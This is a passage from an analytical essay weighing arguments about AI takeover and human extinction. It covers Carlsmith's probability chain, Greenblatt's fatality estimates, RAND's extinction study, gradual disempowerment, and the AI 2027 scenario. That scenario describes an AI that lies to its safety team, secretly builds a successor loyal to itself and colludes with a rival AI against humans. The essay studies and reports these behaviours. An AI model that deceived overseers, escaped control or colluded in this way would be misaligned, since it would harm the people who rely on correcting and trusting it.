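MIRI suggests imagining a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. They would do almost 200 years of thinking in a week. MIRI expects a superintelligence to beat humanity for the same reason that a modern army would beat a medieval one.

MIRI accepts that experiments would slow such a civilization down, but expects it to need fewer of them. Space probe engineers, for example, rely on careful planning and simulations because they can't keep launching probes until one works. This argument makes a large technological lead plausible, but doesn't show how quickly it would arrive.

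Superior intelligence may not be necessary. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could win if they outnumbered people, had more resources and coordinated against them. Large numbers are plausible, since by the estimate in the previous section OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million expert researchers. But people can switch off the data centres where those copies would run, so the copies would need to act together and gain control of their own hardware before their numbers mattered.

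People have advantages too. Carlsmith points out that the world's infrastructure is built around human needs, and that people could use trustworthy AI systems against the others. He expects early failures to provoke responses such as recalls, new laws and international agreements. Nuclear accidents, for example, led several countries to use less nuclear power. Very fast progress would leave less time to respond, and if a system hid its intentions, there would be no early failure to learn from.

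### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, put a probability on a version of the argument. His version covers AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, makes and carries out plans, and understands how gaining power would affect those plans. Such AI need not be superintelligent. The outcome he considers is the permanent disempowerment of humanity, whether or not anyone dies.

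Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column is the product so far.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such AI | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
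| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% because ordinary testing should reveal many problems, and because liability and regulation make doubtful systems less attractive. He gave the fourth 65% because he expected the least careful developers to go ahead anyway and put pressure on the rest. The fifth is lower again because $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from the loss of human control over the world.

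In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. When he made his original estimate of 5%, his lowest and highest plausible inputs gave results of about 1% and about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

The first two premises were forecasts in 2021, and much of what they forecast has since happened. Companies now compete to build AI agents. Klainerman reports that OpenAI used as many as 10,000 of them together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Setting both premises to 1 leaves

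0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

or about 10%. This is probably too low as an update of Carlsmith's own reasoning, because his 40% for the third premise allowed for up to 50 years of progress in alignment. If the systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers have had far less time.

### How multiplying premises can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives the right answer only if each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three premises has an 80% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Someone who considers the premises separately would give each one 50% and multiply these to get 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26%. The first estimate is too low because the truth of the first premise is evidence that alignment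 is hard, which makes the other two more likely.

The number of premises also affects the estimate, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Six premises at 90% each give a combined probability of 53%, and twelve give 28%. Dividing the same argument into smaller steps could therefore make the danger seem smaller.

Carlsmith regards his figure as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false. For instance, someone might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, even if the incentives to do so were weak. The physicist Michael Nielsen looks beyond power-seeking systems. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the basic danger lies in the power superintelligence would confer and in how much easier it would make it to create dangerous technologies.

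All of these errors make the estimate too low, but others make it too high. An argument with few premises can leave out other things that would also have to go wrong. A disaster that made the fourth premise true might frighten governments into acting, which would make the fifth less likely. A forecaster who forgot this would give the fifth too high a probability. Carlsmith added two doubts of his own. The story is very specific, and specific visions of the distant future are usually wrong. The people he discussed it with most also already worried about AI.

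Carlsmith also got about 5% from a version with three premises, but he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so the second result doesn't independently support the first. The original calculation is more useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who expects testing to work will lower the third number, and someone who expects governments to respond in time will lower the fifth.

### Whether trained systems would have such goals

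Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, language models begin by learning to predict human writing. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* argues that systems trained to imitate people do not pose an extinction threat. A faithful imitation of a person would try to take over the world only if the person would. The paper does not make this claim about every kind of AI.

The objection is weaker for the systems that companies now sell, because developers also train them with rewards for completing tasks. MIRI argues that success at long tasks requires something very close to a goal. The chess program Stockfish adjusts its moves when an opponent interferes with its plans, but it keeps playing for a win. A company that wants an AI to finish a large engineering project needs the same persistence, and a sufficiently capable system might treat human interference as another problem to work around.

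But a system can be persistent at a task without having a goal that extends beyond it. Stockfish keeps looking for the best move until a game ends, but it has no goal about whether another game is played. An AI agent could likewise work on a piece of software for a day and then stop, with no goal about what happens the next week. Carlsmith makes a similar point about deception. Pretending to be aligned would make sense for a system only if it had goals about events after its training and being released would advance them enough.

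MIRI has given good reasons to expect persistent systems, but weaker reasons to expect that they will have lasting ambitions for the whole world. Developers could still create such ambitions by accident, or on purpose if they ask AI to run companies or institutions for years. Experiments on current models can partly test which goals training produces.

### Whether a takeover would kill people

An AI that had taken over might have no need to kill anyone. MIRI gives three reasons to expect that it would:

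- People depend on air, water, land and energy that the AI could use for something else.
- People could threaten the AI, if only by building a second superintelligence with different goals.
- Rapidly multiplying factories could make Earth uninhabitable through waste and heat.

The argument does not depend on AI being hostile to people. In an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

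Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts much of this argument but thinks extinction is the less likely result. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that if misaligned AI had seized effectively all power, literal extinction would be about 25% likely, and on average about half of the people now alive would die.

Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no reason to spare people would kill them, probably through industrial expansion. But he thinks a tiny reason could be enough for it to spare them. Keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. An AI that expects to use the resources of much of the universe would lose well under a billionth of them to this delay. Christiano argued similarly in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, estimating that killing people would gain an AI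 between a trillionth and a billionth of the total resources. He still put the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover at about 50%.

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. The motive might come from training, or from a deal with another power that cares about humans, such as an alien civilization. He thinks it would fail to protect people in about a fifth of those cases. An impatient AI might refuse even a month's delay, or several AIs might be racing one another for resources. An AI might also neglect a very small priority, as human organisations often do. After some adjustments, he arrives at a 15% chance of extinction through industrial expansion. He adds about 4% for an AI that wants to kill or drastically alter people, and about 5% for one that kills people to gain or keep power.

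The main question is whether an AI could be misaligned enough to take over and still care a little about people. One reader replied to Redwood Research that an AI would have even slight concern for actual humans only if much of alignment had gone right. In that case, the reader argued, it probably wouldn't take over. The reader put the chance of such concern, from any cause, at no more than 10–15%. Greenblatt puts it at 85%, and his lower estimate of extinction depends heavily on that figure, for which there is hardly any evidence.

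Writers also disagree about how a takeover would unfold. *John Clark Levin's Shortform* argues that people are unlikely to die passively as industry spreads around them, because they would fight back unless they lost all their power almost instantly. Levin therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

Combining Greenblatt's guess with Carlsmith's shows how much the fifth premise matters. With Carlsmith's first two premises set to 1, the chance of permanent disempowerment is 10.4%, and a quarter of that is 2.6%. This is only an illustration, because the two men were not estimating exactly the same event. It agrees in direction with *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023), which compared AI with sets of broadly similar past events and found AI control of the world far more likely than human extinction. Survival under such control could still be an existential catastrophe,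 and on Greenblatt's figures billions of people might die before it began.

### Whether trade or space would save people

People might be worth more to an AI alive than dead. According to the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. An AI could leave humans the work where its advantage is smallest and spend its time on the rest.

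The principle of comparative advantage assumes that each party keeps what it owns. If a person's work is worth 10 units to an AI, but the land and energy that support the person are worth 1,000, the AI gains from trade but would gain 990 units more by taking the land and energy. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* makes the more general point that trade helps people who already have some protection but gives no extra security to those who don't. MIRI gives the example of horses, which people did not keep trading with after the car arrived. They turned many of the surplus animals into glue.

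People might be unable to support themselves through trade even if nobody took anything from them by force. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the market price of human labour could fall below what people need to live on. Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but it doesn't guarantee that wages will cover those needs.

Trade is more promising when fighting is risky for both sides. An AI that expected to lose a war, or to suffer serious damage in winning one, would have a reason to keep its bargains. It would no longer have that reason by the time the fourth premise was true.

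An AI could also avoid conflict with humans by using resources in space, since nearly all matter and energy lies beyond Earth. But its chips, power stations and factories would start out on Earth, and it would have to build up industry here before it could build much elsewhere. Greenblatt's estimate of a month's delay applies to this period, and a patient AI could easily accept that delay. However, people left free on Earth could build a rival. An AI could prevent this by controlling people without killing them, so the resources in space make human survival more likely but do little to protect human freedom.

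### RAND's study of how extinction could happen

In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, asked whether an AI could kill every human if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, since a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the population.

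The team expected some people to survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads. The weapons could not directly hit everyone, irradiate all the usable farmland or raise as much ash as the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team considered pathogens a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, so an AI would need something even deadlier. The team thought that such a pathogen could probably be designed, but that communities would isolate themselves and the AI would have to find some other way to reach them.

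Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, because people could move as far as the poles. But the team concluded that an AI could use geoengineering to deliberately make the whole planet uninhabitable, if it got industry to produce enough of certain very powerful greenhouse gases and no one stopped it.

The original hypothesis therefore fared worst for pathogens and geoengineering, although Vermeer stressed that every scenario would be immensely difficult and that none could happen by accident. The team identified four things that an AI would need:

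- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people.

Vermeer thought it plausible that someone would create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. But he opposed shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is so uncertain. He recommended cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching for new epidemics and funding AI safety research.

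The fourth requirement makes a sudden massacre less plausible. An AI that killed everyone while it still depended on human engineers and power-station workers would soon stop running. It would have to automate their work first, which would take time and might attract attention.

The first requirement, that the AI have extinction as its objective, doesn't fit MIRI's argument well. In that argument, an AI can destroy humanity without aiming to, just as builders kill the plants on a construction site. RAND also studied deliberate attacks in a world that people still ran, not one that an AI had already taken over. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* similarly argues that once people had lost control for good, the AI could take as long as it liked to reach the remaining survivors. RAND's results are good evidence that a quick extermination would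 be hard, but they provide little evidence about what would happen to people over the following centuries.

### The lack of an observed case

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so every premise after the first rests on theory, analogy or evidence from weaker systems. This is the main objection in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025). El Louadi argues that by November 2025, sixty years after Good's paper, no AI had shown sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment that resisted correction. He thinks the story of a coming catastrophe distracts the public from job losses, surveillance and the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

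Some of his evidence is weak. He reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose about fivefold. But the best systems were approaching full marks by then, so large gains were no longer possible. He also cites the smoothness of progress, but Ord showed that smooth progress does not rule out an explosion. The sixty years are also weaker evidence than they appear, because for most of that time computers were far too limited to show any of the three things he was looking for.

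His record also stops before the events of 2026. Since then AI has solved famous mathematical problems, and OpenAI's technology has hacked another company without human direction. These cases are evidence that AI is capable and can act harmfully, but neither establishes that a system had a lasting goal of its own. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that existing systems could not make humanity lose control. They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

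Nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, but researchers can look for the steps that would come before it, such as AI systems hiding their goals or resisting shutdown. Until they have better evidence about those steps in very capable systems, MIRI's confidence of more than 90% is hard to justify, and confidence that a superintelligence would be safe is equally hard to justify.

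## Arguments that humanity would survive in a changed society

Writers who expect humanity to survive a singularity reject different parts of the argument for extinction. Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI, which would leave no separate superintelligence to overpower them. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describe a world in which alignment has worked and AI does the research people want. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to absorb AI gradually, as it absorbed electricity. Jan Kulveit and his colleagues also describe gradual change, but they describe people losing their influence over society without any AI seizing power.

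### Merging with machines

Kurzweil claims that by 2045 "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. The line appears in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical book chapter about him (not Amodei's essay of the same title). Kurzweil sees the merger as the next step in a long trend, since people already carry phones and live with pacemakers. He expects a person's thinking to eventually become mostly machine-based.

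Merging with machines would protect humanity only if brain interfaces arrive before machines far surpass human abilities, nearly everyone can get an interface, and each person remains the same person after merging.

Timing is the weakest point of the proposed merger with AI. Developers can improve software in weeks, but brain implants need surgery and years of trials. Amodei, a former neuroscientist, thinks copying a mind into a computer is almost certainly possible in principle, but probably not within ten years of very powerful AI. Kurzweil's supporters can reply that a superintelligence would design the interface much faster than people could. But then people would need an aligned superintelligence before they could merge with it, so merging could not be what solves alignment. If the machine part did nearly all the thinking, its goals would also largely determine what the merged person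 did.

In the chapter's examples, Kurzweil's predictions about machines were more accurate than his prediction about the human body. He correctly predicted that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000 and that military drones would be common by 2009. But he also said in 2009 that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of 40, which did not happen.

### A century of progress in a decade

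Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doesn't think these AIs would transform the world in days, because growing cells and building hardware would still take time. He finds it equally implausible that they would add little.

Amodei's main estimate is that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often long after they first became possible. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. Amodei infers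 that more talent could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. He is very sceptical of getting a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others. He considers a 95% fall in cancer and a human lifespan of 150 years possible.

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse make a similar estimate for technology as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use Jones's growth equation with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by

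0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year

To make progress ten times as fast for a decade, research effort would have to jump 21.5-fold at the start and then grow by 40% a year. The total increase is

21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620

In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year after it matches human effort, or about ten million-fold in a decade.

Research also needs laboratories and equipment. If these physical inputs have a weight of 30% and do not grow, the required increase in research effort rises from about 620-fold to about 7,400-fold, still far below ten million. But the margin nearly disappears if most experiments have to happen one after another. In a version of the model where progress depends on the logarithm of research effort, ten million times the effort raises technological growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%. That is only slightly above the 15% required, and it ignores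 the growing difficulty of finding ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that their case is then no longer clear. They still think a century in a decade is more likely than not, partly because mathematics and computer science could advance quickly enough to make up for slower fields.

All of this leads to a good outcome only if the AI is aligned. Altman's 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* proposes solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Altman expects the singularity to happen "bit by bit" and people to adapt, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when by default it will not be. Altman does say that people must solve the safety problems, and Amodei says he is describing a world where everything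 goes right. Their essays are therefore useful descriptions of success but give little evidence of how likely it is.

Even with aligned AI, human decisions might not keep up with events. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the history of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier decision. AI advisers could help, but people would still need time to understand the advice and pass laws. Some problems would also arrive before superintelligence could help with them. For instance, an agreement to share power is easier to reach before anyone knows who will have the most.

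Amodei has since put more emphasis on these problems. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he calls for binding regulation, including a government power to block the release of dangerous models. He warns that AI could cause lasting job losses and help someone seize power by surprise. He also expects AI to produce so many new medicines that they overwhelm drug regulators, whose process typically takes seven to eight years. The fast medical progress described in his earlier essay therefore depends on reforming institutions as well as better AI.

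### Slow adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They expect profound effects, but only as people put AI to use, and they think that slow institutions give society time to adapt.

Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide this process into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as a language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Individuals start using the product, perhaps to make simple apps. Finally, organisations and laws change to take full advantage of it. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a more capable model doesn't remove the limits on later stages. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the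 obvious drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss recursive self-improvement because they think an AI cannot overcome outside obstacles by improving its own design.

Similar arguments predate today's AI. In the 1990s the philosopher Max More replied to Vinge that superintelligent machines would still have to work with slow human institutions. The writer Ramez Naam later pointed out that Intel's thousands of engineers already used powerful computers to design better chips without causing an intelligence explosion.

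Radiology is a recent example. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but it employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to the magazine *Prospect*. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction.

Slow adoption protects people only if AI has little effect until someone chooses to use it, and if competition doesn't force everyone to adopt it quickly. Neither condition is certain to hold. AI companies can adopt their own systems almost immediately, and Amodei reports that AI now writes most of the code at the major ones. A software explosion could therefore happen inside a few companies while hospitals and airports stayed much the same. OpenAI's technology also hacked another company, which didn't require that company to adopt it.

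Physical industry might speed up too. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe automated factories that could each build another in two years. If three quarters of them were doing so at any given time, their number would double about every two and a half years. A few countries that allowed this growth could soon have most of the world's industry.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that society can choose to keep its limits on AI. They call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", and they believe people can control AI even without aligning it. Keeping those limits is a reasonable goal, but human survival would then depend on maintaining them under pressure. *ai is not normal technology* accepts that adoption is often slow, but suggests that AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know what will follow the period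 they describe. Their argument against sudden change is strong, but it doesn't rule out a slow change that ends badly.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken people's influence over society. People influence society deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence it because economies, governments and cultures cannot function without them. If AI could replace people in nearly all their economic, political and cultural roles, companies and governments would have less reason to serve them.

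In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People influence production by spending what they earn. If AI did the work, most of that income would go elsewhere unless governments redistributed it. In one simulation that Kulveit and colleagues adapt, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

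Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them, and taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. Police and soldiers can refuse an unjust order, but a government could build AI systems that never would. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to write the laws and explain them.

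Culture depends on people in a similar way. An idea that destroys the communities holding it usually disappears with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. Kulveit and colleagues point to "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now behave the same way with a little prompting. The harm was small, but the example shows how AI can help a cultural pattern persist.

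People could lose influence in relative or absolute terms. In a relative loss, they might be richer than ever while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In an absolute loss, AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford necessities. Only an absolute loss threatens survival, but either is disempowerment if people cannot reverse it.

This account requires AI to become a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every important role. Those who keep humans in charge also have to lose out to competitors who don't, and voters have to fail to stop the process while they still can. The account doesn't require misaligned AI, because every system could obey its owner while society as a whole moved away from what people want.

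One objection is that voters would notice and demand a share of the wealth. Amodei suggests that governments could fund a basic income by taxing AI companies or capital gains. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on the state for income, while the state would no longer need their work or taxes. A basic income could therefore prevent poverty without preserving people's political power. This loss of power is plausible but not inevitable. Norway remained a democracy after it discovered oil, although its government still needs its citizens' work and taxes.

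*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption that AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people gradually lost power. AI development depends on investors, chip factories and electricity, so a collapsing society might stop producing better systems. This objection works well against scenarios of social collapse, but less well against relative disempowerment, where the economy flourishes and AI maintains the factories.

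### Different readings of history

These writers draw different lessons from the Industrial Revolution. Altman sees it as proof that people adapt and find new work. Narayanan and Kapoor stress how hard it would have been at its start to predict electricity or computers. Kulveit and colleagues think earlier technologies left people with influence because economies still needed their labour, so the precedent may not apply to AI.

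Fisher and Severini examine disagreements like these in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". They think the two sides disagree less about the technology than about three wider questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict, and what path technological progress follows. On the last question, they compare how fast bottlenecks grow with how fast innovations that overcome them grow. Depending on which grows faster, progress stagnates, stays steady or leads to a singularity, much as in the growth models described earlier.

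Kurzweil's long argument with the forecaster Theodore Modis shows that a curve fitted to past growth is weak evidence of whether that growth will continue. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off in an S-curve, but thinks that successive technologies together produce exponential growth. Modis thinks the whole process is one large S-curve. The early parts of the two curves look alike, so the same history can fit both. Modis's method has also produced a wrong forecast. In the early 2000s he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet.

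Fisher and Severini are right that knowing how a language model works will not settle such disputes, but evidence can answer the questions that are about AI itself. For example, they report the economist Daron Acemoglu's sceptical argument that systems that learn from human behaviour will not do better than humans. AI has recently solved famous mathematical problems, which is strong evidence against this. These solutions don't show how quickly a hospital or a government will change, so the argument about bottlenecks is still open.

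### Replacement by digital successors

People can also agree on what happens but disagree about whether humanity has survived. In October 2026, Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) reports that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace humanity. This reading is plausible but goes beyond his words, because he did not say what should happen to people afterwards.

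Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, regards replacement by digital beings as extinction, even if its supporters call it progress. Torres makes the same criticism of the blogger Scott Alexander, who wants scientists to have time to solve alignment before anyone builds superintelligence. Alexander wrote that banning superintelligence forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". As Torres describes the plan Alexander supports, people would give all power to trustworthy AIs and could become digital beings if they wished.

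Extinction would mean that eventually no humans were left, and this plan would not by itself cause that, because people could refuse to become digital. It would still disempower people if they could never take power back, even if they had given it away freely and lived well afterwards.

When no biological humans are left, the answer depends on what "humanity" means.

| What happens | Does the human species survive? | Do people survive in any kind of body? | Do conscious heirs survive? |
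|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses to upload, and the uploads are conscious and the same people | No | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone uploads, but the uploads are not conscious | No | No | No |
| People freely stop having children and leave conscious AIs behind | No | No | Yes |
| Conscious AIs kill everyone and continue civilization | No | No | Yes |

The factual dispute is over whether a digital mind is conscious and whether an upload is the same person or a copy, and nobody has a reliable test for either question.

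Which column to use depends on one's values. Someone who cares about the human species will call all four cases extinction, while someone who cares about individual people will count the first as survival if uploading preserves them. The last column is a poor definition of survival on its own, because the answer is the same whether people die out peacefully or AIs murder them.

How people disappear also matters. Some people think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it causes, so they would see nothing wrong with everyone freely choosing to have no children. Others also count the loss of everything humanity could have done later. Some of this second group would accept digital successors as compensation, but the rest would not, because the successors would not be human.

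It would be difficult to get everyone's consent to hand control to AI. Torres argues that almost nobody wants AI to take over, and that those who do have not thought through how it would happen. A few enthusiasts could upload themselves without deciding for anyone else. But if they also gave AI control over the resources and laws that everyone else depended on, people who had never agreed could lose their future.

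## The argument that one leader could prevent a destructive contest

Competition worsens many of the dangers described so far. A developer that expects to lose a race has a reason to skip safety tests, and a state that fears its rival has a reason to let AI run its weapons. Some writers conclude that humanity would be safer if one party got far ahead of all the others. That leader could take its time over alignment and stop anyone else from building a dangerous system.

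Four things have to be true for this to work:

1. Several rival superintelligences would fight one another, or would discard human interests in order to compete.
2. Rapid self-improvement can put one party far ahead.
3. That party can stop its rivals without causing a catastrophe.
4. The leader is itself safe.

The third premise largely determines how useful a lead is. A leader that cannot stop its rivals can slow down only until they catch up, so a six-month lead allows at most six months of extra safety work. If the leader could stop them, it could spend decades on that work.

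### From the singleton to a national lead

Bostrom (2005) made the general argument in *What is a Singleton?* that any singleton, good or bad, could solve global coordination problems. In these problems, everyone would gain if all parties held back, but a party that held back alone would put itself at a disadvantage. His first example was an arms race with weapons powerful enough to cause extinction. Another was a race to settle space, in which the competitors would use up resources that everyone could have shared.

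One singleton Bostrom imagined is a superintelligent machine that enforces a few basic rules and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. He thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into states and international organisations.

A single party could create a singleton by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, for which Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* set the bar at "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote this definition and argue that no state should race to get such an advantage. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the best humans at all intellectual work.)

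In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead of China, partly for safety. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could give up part of its lead to do extra work on alignment during the intelligence explosion. Washington could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

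Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote this passage and find several gaps in the plan. China would have to let the United States build superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences. It would also have to want a safety regime, but Rendall and his co-authors think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

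### Three kinds of leader

Aschenbrenner's leader is a state, but Bostrom's could be almost anything. This matters because different kinds of leaders can fail in different ways.

| Leader | Why it would restrain its rivals | How it could still harm people |
|---|---|---|
| An AI acting for itself | Other AIs could interfere with its goals | Its goals may leave no room for people, and nobody can correct it |
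| A company or state that controls an AI | It fears its rivals or wants to dominate them | It could lose control of the AI, or a few insiders could use the AI to seize power |
| A coalition of states or companies | Its members all fear an accident or a war | Members could cheat, or could shut everyone else out |

An intelligence explosion might produce an AI that nobody can resist, but that is weak evidence that the state that built the AI would control it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very fast progress makes loss of control more likely. The same speed that gives a state a large lead could therefore also leave it unable to use that lead.

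### The two endings of "AI 2027"

The fictional scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) shows how different leaders might use the same lead. In it, an American company, OpenBrain, is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By October 2027, OpenBrain depends on an AI called Agent-4 for its research, and the safety team suspects that Agent-4 is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it.

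In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue because a pause might hand the lead to China. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. OpenBrain's lead grows to three months. China offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the company's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?"

Agent-5 then makes itself indispensable to politicians, businesses and the armed forces. China's AI is also misaligned, and the two systems agree to support each other against humans. They propose a peace treaty under which both countries replace their AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the old AIs' goals. For a while, people enjoy cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income. In mid-2030, when people are an obstacle to its expansion, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons. Most people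 die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers discover that Agent-4 has been lying, shut it down and build Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Agent-4 could make AI research 70 times as fast, but Safer-1 makes it only 20 times, so OpenBrain loses its whole lead. The president then closes the AI projects of five other American companies and has them sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, and the company slowly pulls ahead again.

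By April 2028 OpenBrain has a superintelligence, Safer-4, which turns out to be aligned. China's AI privately offers to betray China, and the two systems divide the resources of space, with most going to Safer-4. In 2030 the AIs organize a bloodless coup in China, and countries join a world government under American control.

People survive this second ending and live well, but a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the AI. Elections continue, although nobody tells the public that the released AI has instructions to improve people's opinions of AI. Whether this outcome counts as transformation or disempowerment depends on whether voters could still take control back from the committee. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the team's later work, call it an irreversible concentration of power.

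Kokotajlo and colleagues were trying to predict events and did not recommend either ending. Their story can't show how likely its events are, but it is a useful test of the leader argument. OpenBrain has the same lead in both versions, and everyone dies in one of them. In the other, the writers chose to make its Safer-4 model aligned, but OpenBrain uses up its lead on safety and needs the government to give it a new one. Some of its researchers still beg for more time before the company goes beyond Safer-4, and they don't get it because DeepCent is close behind.

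### Whether rival superintelligences would fight

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes one way that a contest could turn violent. In a "flash war", automated weapons on two sides react to each other so quickly that they do great damage before any human understands what is happening. He compares this to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. A flash war requires neither superintelligence nor hostile goals, so it could happen well before a singularity.

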